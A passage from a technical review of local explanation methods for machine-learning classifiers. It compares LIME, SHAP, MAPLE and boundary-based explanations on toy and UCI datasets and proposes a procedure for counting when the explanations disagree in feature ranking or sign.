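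| Sepal length | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sepal width | 0 | 0 |

LIME gives sepal length about as much weight as petal width, although sepal length has no effect on the boundary at xb. The petal measurements lose weight because their effects on the two planes push towards opposite classes and partly cancel. Vlassopoulos and colleagues saw the same thing in one of their picture examples, where every method except their own missed the importance of petal length.

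The experiment doesn't show how much of LIME's error comes from averaging when LIME receives probabilities. In the picture version, LIME explained a neural network's probabilities, and its similarity to the closest plane was 0.570, against 0.858 for the boundary method. The similar pattern suggests that averaging accounts for much of the error there too, but that version adds a network and a learned image representation, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the score. The test also can't show whether LIME describes a score well, because a flat score has a slope of zero everywhere except at the boundary.

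### Islands, strips and squares

DBA began in a master's thesis by Vlassopoulos (2019), *Decision Boundary Approximation*, which tested an earlier version of the method on 200 points from the moons dataset. The classifiers were an SVM and several nearest-neighbour models, which give a point the majority class among its closest training cases. Vlassopoulos explained ten points, repeating each explanation 100 times and varying the number of samples from 50 to 6,000, but did not compare the method with LIME.

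For the SVM example shown in detail, fewer than 100 samples sometimes put the two features in the wrong order, while 100 to 1,000 were enough for a stable explanation. That range applies to two features and a smooth boundary. Explanations of a model that predicts by copying the nearest case were about as stable as those of the SVM, even though that model overfits badly. Vlassopoulos suggests this is because its boundary, though complicated overall, is often straight over short distances. A stable explanation is therefore no evidence that the nearby boundary reflects a real pattern in the data. For one point, the method clearly explained the boundary of a small isolated region that existed only because of overfitting.

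Another point lay far from the main boundary, with several small islands in between. Only 11% of the samples had the same class as the explained point. The fitted model put every sample in the other class, so it agreed with the classifier on 89% of them. Fidelity should be reported with the class balance, because a model that always predicts the same class can score well when most samples belong to that class.

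The thesis also has two pictures of LIME failing on decision trees. In the first, the explained point's class occupies a vertical strip, so raising or lowering the horizontal feature far enough changes the class. LIME's line is tilted, which gives weight to the vertical feature even though the tree ignores it. In the second, the class occupies a square with the point at its centre, and LIME returns a diagonal line parallel to none of the sides. If the samples are spread evenly around the point, the effects of opposite sides cancel exactly, so the line's direction is probably little more than sampling noise. A boundary explanation would pick one side of the square, but that choice is also arbitrary because all four sides are equally close to the centre.

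Vlassopoulos argues in the same thesis that LIME can't learn class labels properly, because samples from the other class are usually far away and get little weight. This is a fair concern about narrow kernels, and a reason to be cautious about the tabular AIris result, where LIME was given only labels. But the default kernel for five features is wide enough to cover both classes, so vanishing weights are unlikely to explain the error there.

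### A different surrogate on the same moons

In *FAT Forensics*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) describe a toolbox for assembling custom surrogates from separate parts. They demonstrate it on the two moons dataset with a linear surrogate that copies LIME and with a decision tree. An almost vertical line would fit the boundary well near the explained point, but the layout of the rest of the data tilted the linear surrogate's line. The tree neatly separated the left arm of one moon.

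The comparison consists of two plots without any measurements. It also favored the tree, whose splits are all vertical or horizontal, because the boundary there was nearly vertical. If the same moons were rotated by 45°, the tree would have to approximate the boundary with a staircase. A tree also returns rules, which a user has to convert into weights before comparing them with a normal vector. Sokol and colleagues show that a more flexible surrogate can follow a boundary that a straight line misses, but this doesn't establish whether the score around x0 slopes the same way.

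### True of what?

The boundary's known normal vector is the correct reference only for explanations of the decision. LIME's 0.665 shows that it described the boundary badly, but judging how well it describes a score would require the score's true slope at x0. None of the experiments above includes that slope, so they favour boundary explanations by design.

Some recent benchmarks instead base the reference explanation on class scores. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 5,000 synthetic cases with three classes and 20 features, only five of which matter. In its nonlinear dataset, one class's score is sin(x0) + x1², where x0 and x1 are the first two features. The reference explanation multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the true score function for that feature, which gives the feature's contribution to the score. Even in the benchmark's linear dataset, this needn't match the boundary, which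 depends on the difference between two classes' weights.

Those references also come from the formula that generated the labels, while the methods explain a neural network trained on those labels. *XAI-Units* (2025) objects to this practice because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. It argues that reference explanations are trustworthy only when the researcher also builds the model by hand. The tabular AIris test meets this condition because the model being explained is the rule itself.

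Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also separate what is true of the data from what is true of the model, and choose the model. Their reference importance for a part of the input is

f(x) − f(x with that part removed)

They apply this to images, time series and tables, and report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. But removing a feature from a table means giving it some other value, so this reference depends on the replacement values, as a deletion test does.

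*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses a fixed ranking of four features for each synthetic dataset as the reference in its additional tests. This can reveal when a method highlights an irrelevant feature, but it can't show which of two conflicting rankings is correct for a single case, because the correct local order may change from one case to the next.

### Suppressor variables

Synthetic data can also expose confusion about what an explanation describes. Suppose the result of a blood test rises with both a disease and dehydration, and a second test measures only dehydration. The second test can't detect the disease by itself, but subtracting its result from the first makes the first more accurate. A feature like the second test is called a suppressor.

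Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a two-feature version:

x1 = z + η and x2 = η

where z is the class, written as −1 or 1, and η is noise. The difference x1 − x2 equals z, so a classifier with weights 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. In their more general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and the best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

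1 : −c × s1/s2

Unless c is zero, x2 gets some weight, and it can get more than x1 if the noise in x1 is large and strongly correlated with x2.

The classifier is linear, so its gradient and its boundary's normal vector are the same, and LIME also gives weight to x2. Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the class. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark, uses the same definition and finds that many popular methods do poorly. Wilming and colleagues show that removing features, as a deletion test does, has the same problem, because the classifier gets worse without x2. One method they examine, which reports each feature's covariance with the classifier's output instead of the weights, gives x2 a score of zero.

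A doctor who sees a large weight on the second blood test, x2, may wrongly conclude that it is a sign of the disease. But the classifier uses that test, and raising its value with the other held fixed pushes the prediction the other way. An explanation that gave it zero weight would be unfaithful to both the score and the boundary. Suppressors therefore can't show whether a surrogate or a boundary explanation is more faithful. They can help check the reference, because a benchmark that expects zero for x2 tests knowledge of the data rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

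### A toy test that separates slope from shape

A better toy test would vary the score's slope and the boundary's shape independently and know the right answer for both. Building the classifier by hand makes this possible:

f(x) = L(x) × exp(a · (x − x0))

As in the worked example, L alone fixes the boundary, and the slope of f at x0 is the slope of L plus L(x0) × a. To give the score any chosen slope g at x0, set

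a = (g − slope of L at x0) / L(x0)

For the shape, take x0 = (0, 0) and

L(x) = x1 + 2x2 − 2 + κ(2x1 − x2)³

The boundary is the straight line from the worked example when κ = 0, and bends away from that line on either side of xb when κ = 0.05. The cubic term and its slopes are zero at both x0 and xb, so the nearest boundary point stays at (0.4, 0.8), the boundary's normal vector there is still (1, 2), and the slope of L at x0 is also (1, 2).

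Combining the two boundaries with two scores gives four classifiers. The table shows the ratio of the x1 coefficient to the x2 coefficient for a linear surrogate fitted to the score, using many equally weighted, normally distributed samples around x0. The correct ratio for the decision is 1:2 in every row.

| Boundary | Exponential factor | True slopes at x0 | Narrow surrogate (standard deviation 0.1) | Wide surrogate (standard deviation 1) |
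|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | none | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 |
| Straight | exp(0.75x2) | 1 : 0.5 | 1 : 0.51 | 1 : 1.63 |
| Bent | none | 1 : 2 | 1.02 : 1.99 | 2.50 : 1.25 |
| Bent | exp(0.75x2) | 1 : 0.5 | 1.02 : 0.50 | 2.67 : 0.35 |

The top row is a control, so if the two explanations disagree there, the code or the units are wrong. In the next row, the narrow surrogate correctly describes the score and ranks x1 first, and widening it happens to restore the boundary's order. With the bent boundary and no exponential factor, the narrow surrogate agrees with the boundary and the wide one reverses the ranking. A reversal caused by slope can therefore appear at a width where a reversal caused by shape disappears. However, the steeper factor exp(3x1) puts x1 first at both widths, so this pattern isn't a rule for real classifiers.

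The test should vary the boundary explanation's sampling radius as well as LIME's width, because the radius can change the ranking. Around xb, a small radius gives 1 : 2 for all four classifiers. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, a least-squares fit to the classes gives about 1.9 : 1.5 on the bent boundary, so the boundary explanation also ranks x1 first.

The test should then measure each explanation's angle to g and its angle to the true normal vector. Repeating the test with 0/1 outputs in place of the score, as in AIris, rules out the score's slope as a cause of error. On the straight boundary, any surrogate fitted to a neighborhood wide enough to include both classes should then point in the right direction, and any errors on the bent boundary must come from averaging.

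Two features are enough to find mistakes in the method. To check whether the results hold in larger tables, the researcher can add columns that the classifier ignores, bringing the total to five features and then twenty, and rerun LIME with its default width and the boundary search with the same number of queries. The researcher can also move x0 closer to the boundary and farther away, because one convenient point can make either method look good. After that, the researcher can train an ordinary classifier on cases labelled by f. Its boundary and slopes will differ somewhat from the formula's, so the correct answers have to come from the trained classifier, for example from its gradients at x0 and xb.

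## Tests on real tabular data

Even though the correct boundary for a real dataset isn't known in advance, an analyst can often work out which explanation is right for a particular case, because they can query the classifier at any point and some classifiers have formulas that give their slopes exactly. Published comparisons rarely do this. Most report averages over a dataset, which show little about how often two features swap ranks or a feature's sign flips.

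### The heart disease case

Vlassopoulos and colleagues used the heart disease dataset from the public UCI repository. It has 13 features for each of 303 patients and a label for whether the patient had heart disease. Because linear weights are hard to interpret for categorical features with more than two values, they merged the categories of two such features into two values each. They dropped two others, chest pain type and "slope", whose categories had no natural grouping, and standardised the remaining 11 features.

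They then trained a support vector machine (SVM) on 242 patients, with the same settings as in their Moons experiment. It correctly classified 85.24% of the other 61. For LIME, they again used Platt scaling to convert the SVM's outputs to probabilities. The classes given by these probabilities matched the SVM's own for 99.6% of patients, which works out to all but one. Each method drew 500 samples per explanation, and LIME's kernel width was 0.75√11, or about 2.5.

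For one patient, the two explanations broadly agreed except on "ca", the number of major vessels (0 to 3). DBA-TAB gave ca a large positive influence on the prediction of heart disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. DBA-TAB's direction was much better at finding the nearest part of the decision boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues conclude that explaining the boundary and explaining the probabilities around the patient were incompatible goals in this case.

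Over all 303 patients, the average distance to a changed decision was 1.18 for DBA-TAB and 1.30 for LIME. They find the closeness of these figures somewhat reassuring, but the averages are compatible with many reversals. Suppose the boundary is flat, all 11 features have equal weight, and an explanation is perfect except for one reversed sign. Its path to the boundary is then 22% longer than the shortest one. LIME's average path was 10% longer than DBA-TAB's, so nearly half the patients could have a reversal of that size. If the feature with the reversed sign accounted for a quarter of the squared length of the normal vector, the path would be twice as long as the shortest one, and the same average would allow about one such patient in ten.

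LIME's negative sign for ca is also weak evidence about the score. Its surrogates had an average R² of 46.4%, so they left more than half the variation in the probabilities unexplained, even on their own samples. With 11 features and this kernel width, the weighted samples are centred 76% of the way from the patient to the average patient, so the sign may not describe the score around this patient.

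### Checks that would decide it

The SVM's output is a smooth formula, which makes the case easier to settle than most. For a patient x, the output is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ × exp(−½‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the sum runs over the training patients xᵢ, and aᵢ is positive for those with heart disease, negative for those without, and zero for those the SVM doesn't use. The slope for ca is

Σ aᵢ × exp(−½‖x − xᵢ‖²) × (caᵢ − ca)

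The slope is positive if similar patients with heart disease have a higher ca than x and similar patients without heart disease have a lower ca. It can be calculated at x0 and at the nearest boundary point in a few lines of code, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Slope for ca at x0 | Slope for ca at xb | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | Both signs are right, for different targets |
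| positive | positive | LIME's sign is wrong for the score near the patient |
| negative | negative | DBA-TAB's sign is wrong for the nearest boundary |
| positive | negative | Each sign is wrong for its own target |

A negative slope at x0 is quite possible, because this SVM's score depends heavily on nearby training patients. A training patient three units away has about 1% of the influence of an identical one, and two patients with 11 standardised features are typically 4.7 units apart. The slope may therefore come from a handful of similar patients. If the few most similar ones with heart disease have a low ca, raising ca lowers the score, even if a high ca is associated with heart disease across the whole table.

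The conversion to probabilities also needs checking, because the paper's description fits two versions of Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation that the scikit-learn software offers. The first passes the SVM's output through a single rising curve, which can't change the sign of a slope. The second averages five SVMs, each trained on a different four-fifths of the patients, and that average can slope differently from the original SVM. If the paper used the second, LIME and DBA-TAB were explaining slightly different classifiers.

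A single-feature sweep takes little computation here because ca has only four possible values. Repeating LIME with new seeds, more samples, and samples drawn close to the patient would show whether its negative sign for ca is stable.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues report none of these checks and don't count how many other patients have a reversal. The case shows that the two methods can give opposite signs on real data, but it doesn't establish that both were right or how common such reversals are.

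### Four more datasets

The same paper compares DBA-TAB, LIME and MAPLE on four other UCI datasets, each with a different classifier. A neural network predicted whether an abalone (a shellfish) has more than ten rings, a random forest classified breast tumours, 70 boosted one-split trees detected heart arrhythmia, and a second neural network distinguished American from European accents. Test accuracy ranged from 81.9% to 95%. In the table, "failures" are cases where the explanation's direction never reached the boundary, and DBA-TAB had none.

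| Dataset (features, as reported) | DBA-TAB distance | LIME distance | LIME failures | LIME R² | MAPLE distance | MAPLE failures | MAPLE R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (9) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0% | 66.7% | 0.38 | 10.1% | 46.2% |
| Breast Cancer (32) | 2.03 | 2.57 | 2.2% | 79.1% | 4.68 | 29.3% | 84.4% |
| Arrhythmia (279) | 1.03 | 2.92 | 9.9% | 61.1% | 8.92 | 5.0% | 94.7% |
| Accent (32) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0% | 84.4% | 1.15 | 0% | 68.5% |

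DBA-TAB had the shortest distance every time, which is expected because it was the only method tuned on distance. The distances leave out every case in which any method failed, so the Breast Cancer averages omit at least 29% of the test cases, and the true gaps are probably larger. LIME failed more often than MAPLE on Arrhythmia according to the figures Vlassopoulos and colleagues report, although they write that it failed less often on both datasets where it failed at all.

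On Arrhythmia, MAPLE's fit to the score had an R² of 94.7%, yet moving along its directions took 8.7 times as long to reach the boundary as moving along DBA-TAB's. This is weak evidence that a good explanation of the score can be a bad explanation of the decision, because the R² is hard to trust. The dataset has only 452 patients, and an unpenalised linear model with 279 coefficients can fit that many cases closely even if the features are irrelevant. LIME has the same problem. With its 500 samples, fitting pure noise would give an R² of about 56%, not far below the reported 61.1%. DBA-TAB also had just 500 samples for its 279 coefficients, so its ranking of the minor features is probably mostly noise, although its overall direction was useful.

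The Breast Cancer dataset is better evidence that a surrogate with a better local fit can be worse at reaching the decision boundary, because it has far fewer features and overfitting is less of a concern. MAPLE had a higher R² than LIME there, but failed to reach the boundary in 29.3% of cases, compared with 2.2% for LIME. The comparison is still imperfect because each method's R² comes from its own samples.

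The Arrhythmia classifier also allows an exact check that isn't in the paper. Each of its 70 one-split trees uses one feature, so at least 200 features affect neither the score nor the decision. Any weight on those features is an error, whether the explanation is of the score or the decision. MAPLE fits its linear model to real patients, so it can give an unused feature a large weight because that feature is correlated with one the classifier does use. Moving along the unused feature doesn't change the score or the decision, so it lengthens the route to the boundary.

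LIME probably also does poorly on this dataset because there are 279 features. With that many, its default kernel centres the weighted samples 99% of the way to the average patient, so every patient gets nearly the same explanation. The number of features doesn't fully explain LIME's results, though. The Accent and Breast Cancer datasets have the same reported number, but LIME's path was 11% longer than DBA-TAB's on one and 27% longer on the other.

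### Local fidelity on real tables

Laugel and colleagues repeated their half-moons comparison on four UCI datasets. They kept only the numerical columns, trained a random forest of 200 trees on 80% of each dataset, and explained its predictions for the remaining cases. The table gives the average local fidelity, measured by AUC in a ball around each case, with standard deviations in brackets. The ball's radius was 5% of the distance to the farthest case.

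| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, narrower kernel | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) |
| Credit card default | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.07) |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.98 (0.02) |

Narrowing LIME's kernel removed most of the gap on half-moons, but on these tables it raised the score by at most 0.03, and on tennis it lowered the score by 0.02. This happened even though Laugel and colleagues chose the width for its performance on each dataset. The result is consistent with how LIME draws its samples. When there are many features, hardly any samples fall near x0, so a narrower kernel leaves little data for fitting the surrogate.

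The experiment doesn't include a surrogate fitted to samples drawn tightly around x0. Unlike LIME, LocalSurrogate samples in a small region, centres that region on the boundary, and fits classes instead of probabilities, so the table can't show which of these differences raised the score. The test also favours boundary explanations, because it is based on classes. The averages may mainly cover cases close to the boundary, because AUC is undefined elsewhere.

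AUC doesn't depend on where a surrogate puts its dividing line, so it partly measures direction. If the boundary were flat and ran through the centre of the ball, an AUC of 0.67 would correspond to an angle of very roughly 70° between the explanation and the normal vector, and 0.85 to about 40°. The conversion is crude because a random forest's boundary is neither flat nor smooth, but it suggests that LocalSurrogate's rankings for the credit data could also contain many errors.

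Two later boundary methods also did well against LIME in their own evaluations. Adhikari and colleagues reported that LEAFAGE was more faithful overall when the classifier's boundary was nonlinear. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six UCI tables with three neural networks each. They reported better fidelity and stability, but they scored each method's fidelity on its own neighbourhood. Neither group counted reversals.

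### Comparisons among score explanations

LIME and SHAP can also disagree on real tables when no boundary method is involved. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, explained random forests on four UCI tables, including the heart disease data with all 13 features. They compared LIME, three versions of SHAP, Tree Interpreter (which adds up contributions along each tree's branches), and a method they call "local surrogates". This last method shouldn't be confused with the boundary method LocalSurrogate. They describe it as fitting a simple model around the explained case, and they cite a textbook for it rather than Laugel and colleagues.

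On the heart disease data, Kernel SHAP and Tree Interpreter put the same ten features in the same order, while LIME's order matched no other method's. LIME was also the outlier on the German credit data, where it shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. Two random lists of ten from that dataset's 23 features would share four or five.

In the study, most methods shared 90% of their top ten features on the Adult census data. That is the lowest overlap possible, because the dataset has 11 features and any two lists of ten must share at least nine. The claim that local surrogates explain 100% of the heart disease model's output with five features is doubtful, because the same table of results lists six features as the number needed for 90%.

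We can't tell from these results which explanation is faithful, because Ayad and colleagues had no correct answer for the real tables. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) do have one in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. Their method, RENTT, rewrites a network built from linear pieces as an equivalent decision tree. Each leaf holds the exact linear formula the network uses in that region, so the coefficients in the leaf containing x0 are the true slopes of the output at x0. They compared RENTT with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, which fixes the features at their values one by one and records how the average prediction changes.

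The other methods' importances differed from RENTT's by 153% to 549% of the typical importance size on regression tasks, and by roughly 1,700% to 10,400% on classification tasks. Monke and colleagues conclude that common methods fail to reproduce the ground truth.

Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions. The comparison used feature contributions, which RENTT measures from a reference of zero and SHAP from the average case. On the paper's own linear test function, SHAP and RENTT agreed after correction for the different references. For classification, RENTT also leaves out the network's final conversion to probabilities, so its contributions are on something like a log-odds scale, whereas the standard methods are normally applied to probabilities. That difference in scale alone could produce very large relative errors.

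Their other test ran each method on both the network and its equivalent tree. LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs should get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. But BreakDown's results for the two models differed by more than 200% on three classification datasets. A difference that big suggests the two models weren't returning the same kind of output, or that the typical importance was close to zero, which inflates a relative error. Monke and colleagues suggest the second cause.

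RENTT still allows a sharper test than the one in the paper. An analyst can compare the order and signs of its slopes (the paper's "feature effects") with those of a tightly fitted surrogate of the same output. For a single case, the network's gradient gives the same slopes with less work.

### Whole numbers, categories and correlated features

Five of the 11 features in the heart disease experiment have only two values. The standard deviation of such a feature is at most half the gap between its values, so switching it moves a patient by at least two standardised units. The average distance to the boundary was 1.18 units. For a typical patient, the nearest boundary point therefore leaves each two-valued feature unchanged or moves it only part of the way to its other value, for example to a sex between male and female.

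The normal vector at such a point accurately describes the SVM's formula, which accepts fractions, but not a change that could happen to a patient. For two-valued features, the analyst should switch the value and record the effect on the score and the decision. For a feature with several unordered categories, such as the chest pain type that the experiment left out, the analyst can try each category and report the results separately from the linear weights.

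LIME's samples have the same defect. With binning off, LIME draws ca from a normal distribution, which produces fractional and negative numbers of vessels. For this SVM, unrealistic samples also tend to lie far from every training patient, where all the exponential terms are small and the output is close to the constant b. To check whether this matters, the analyst can round ca and the two-valued features in each sample to permitted values, refit the surrogate and see whether the sign of ca's weight changes.

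Correlated features also make it unclear what "nearest" should mean. DBA-TAB requires decorrelated features, but the description of the heart disease experiment mentions only standardising them. Suppose income and savings, which have weights of 2 and 1 in the bank's linear classifier, have a correlation of 0.8. Under ordinary distance, the shortest route to approval raises income and savings in the ratio 2:1. Under a distance that accounts for the correlation, raising both together counts as a smaller change, and the shortest route has the ratio 2.8:2.6. The classifier's weights are the same at both boundary points because the boundary is straight. On a curved boundary, the two distances can lead to points with different weights and hence to different rankings.

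Decorrelating replaces the original features with mixtures of them, so the analyst has to convert the fitted coefficients back to the original features before ranking those features.

### When another model gives the same predictions

Many classifiers can fit the same table with similar accuracy, and their explanations can differ more than those of two methods applied to one classifier. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, including one on heart disease, and kept the test cases for which all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two of these models, their SHAP rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

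Among 200 people in the Adult data for whom a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a logistic regression made the same prediction, XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age. For 99.5% of these people, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign in the logistic regression's explanations but miss it in XGBoost's.

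The paper attributes the gap to the type of model, but the SHAP method changed with the model. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and these can differ in the output they explain and in how they fill in missing features. When the study used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The author attributes this drop to LIME's linear fits, but using a single method may also have contributed.

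A second experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training. XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But at its default settings XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect, and the experiment probably compared identical models. Neural networks are a better test because their training is random. In 34.4% of comparisons between two of them, the correlation was below 0.5.

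Retraining a classifier between the LIME and boundary-method runs could therefore cause a reversal by itself, even if the predicted class stays the same.

Refitting the classifier on resampled data and repeating the whole comparison is also worthwhile. If the slope for ca changed sign between refitted SVMs, the original explanation would still be faithful to the original SVM, but a doctor would have little reason to treat the slope's sign as a stable property of the patients' data.

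### How to measure the frequency of reversals

None of these studies counts how often a surrogate explanation and a boundary explanation of the same prediction conflict. Anyone with a trained classifier can do so for their own data:

1. Save one classifier, and fix the output, the threshold and the units of every feature.
2. Choose the cases before computing any explanations, either the whole test set or a random sample of it. Record each case's distance to the boundary.
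3. For each case, fit a surrogate to samples drawn around x0, with three or more spreads and 20 seeds for each. If the organisation uses LIME at its default settings, run that as well and report it separately.
4. Search for xb with at least two methods and keep the nearest point. Fit the boundary explanation there, again with several radii and 20 seeds for each.
5. Score each explanation against its own target on fresh samples. Set aside cases where either one does no better than a model that ignores every feature, and report how many there were.
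6. Count a ranking reversal only if each method gives its own order in at least 19 of the 20 runs, and the larger weight exceeds the smaller by at least 20% in both explanations.
7. Count a sign reversal only if each sign is equally stable and the feature's weight is at least a tenth of the largest weight in both explanations.
8. Run the same procedure on a logistic regression trained on the same table.

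The last step measures false alarms by running the same procedure on a logistic regression. Its two explanations should never conflict, so any reversals must come from the procedure. If reversals appear in 4% of cases with the logistic regression and 6% with the real classifier, only the difference of 2 percentage points is left to explain.

The 19-of-20 rule removes most of the noise from random seeds. If one method ordered two features at random, the pair would pass the rule for that method about once in 25,000 times. The other cutoffs are arbitrary, so the analyst should set them in advance and report how the results change with stricter and looser ones. The analyst should also keep results for different spreads and radii separate, since pooling them would hide a reversal that appears at only one setting.

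Three figures are worth reporting: the share of cases where the two methods disagree on the top feature, the share with at least one sign reversal among the top five features of either explanation, and the share of all feature pairs ranked in opposite order. Counting every case with any reversed pair would exaggerate the problem, because 11 features form 55 pairs and a swap between the ninth and tenth rarely matters.

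In a small table, the count gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If 6 of the 61 test patients in the heart disease data had a sign reversal, the rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of nearly 5%. Including the 242 training patients would narrow the interval, and it is legitimate because the question is about the classifier's behaviour, not its accuracy. However, the SVM's output may differ between patients it was trained on and new ones, so the two groups need separate rates.

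The analyst should also break the results down by distance to the boundary, since reversals caused by the slope changing direction should be rarer close to it. The reversal rate depends on the classifier as much as on the table, so the analyst should measure it again after any retraining.
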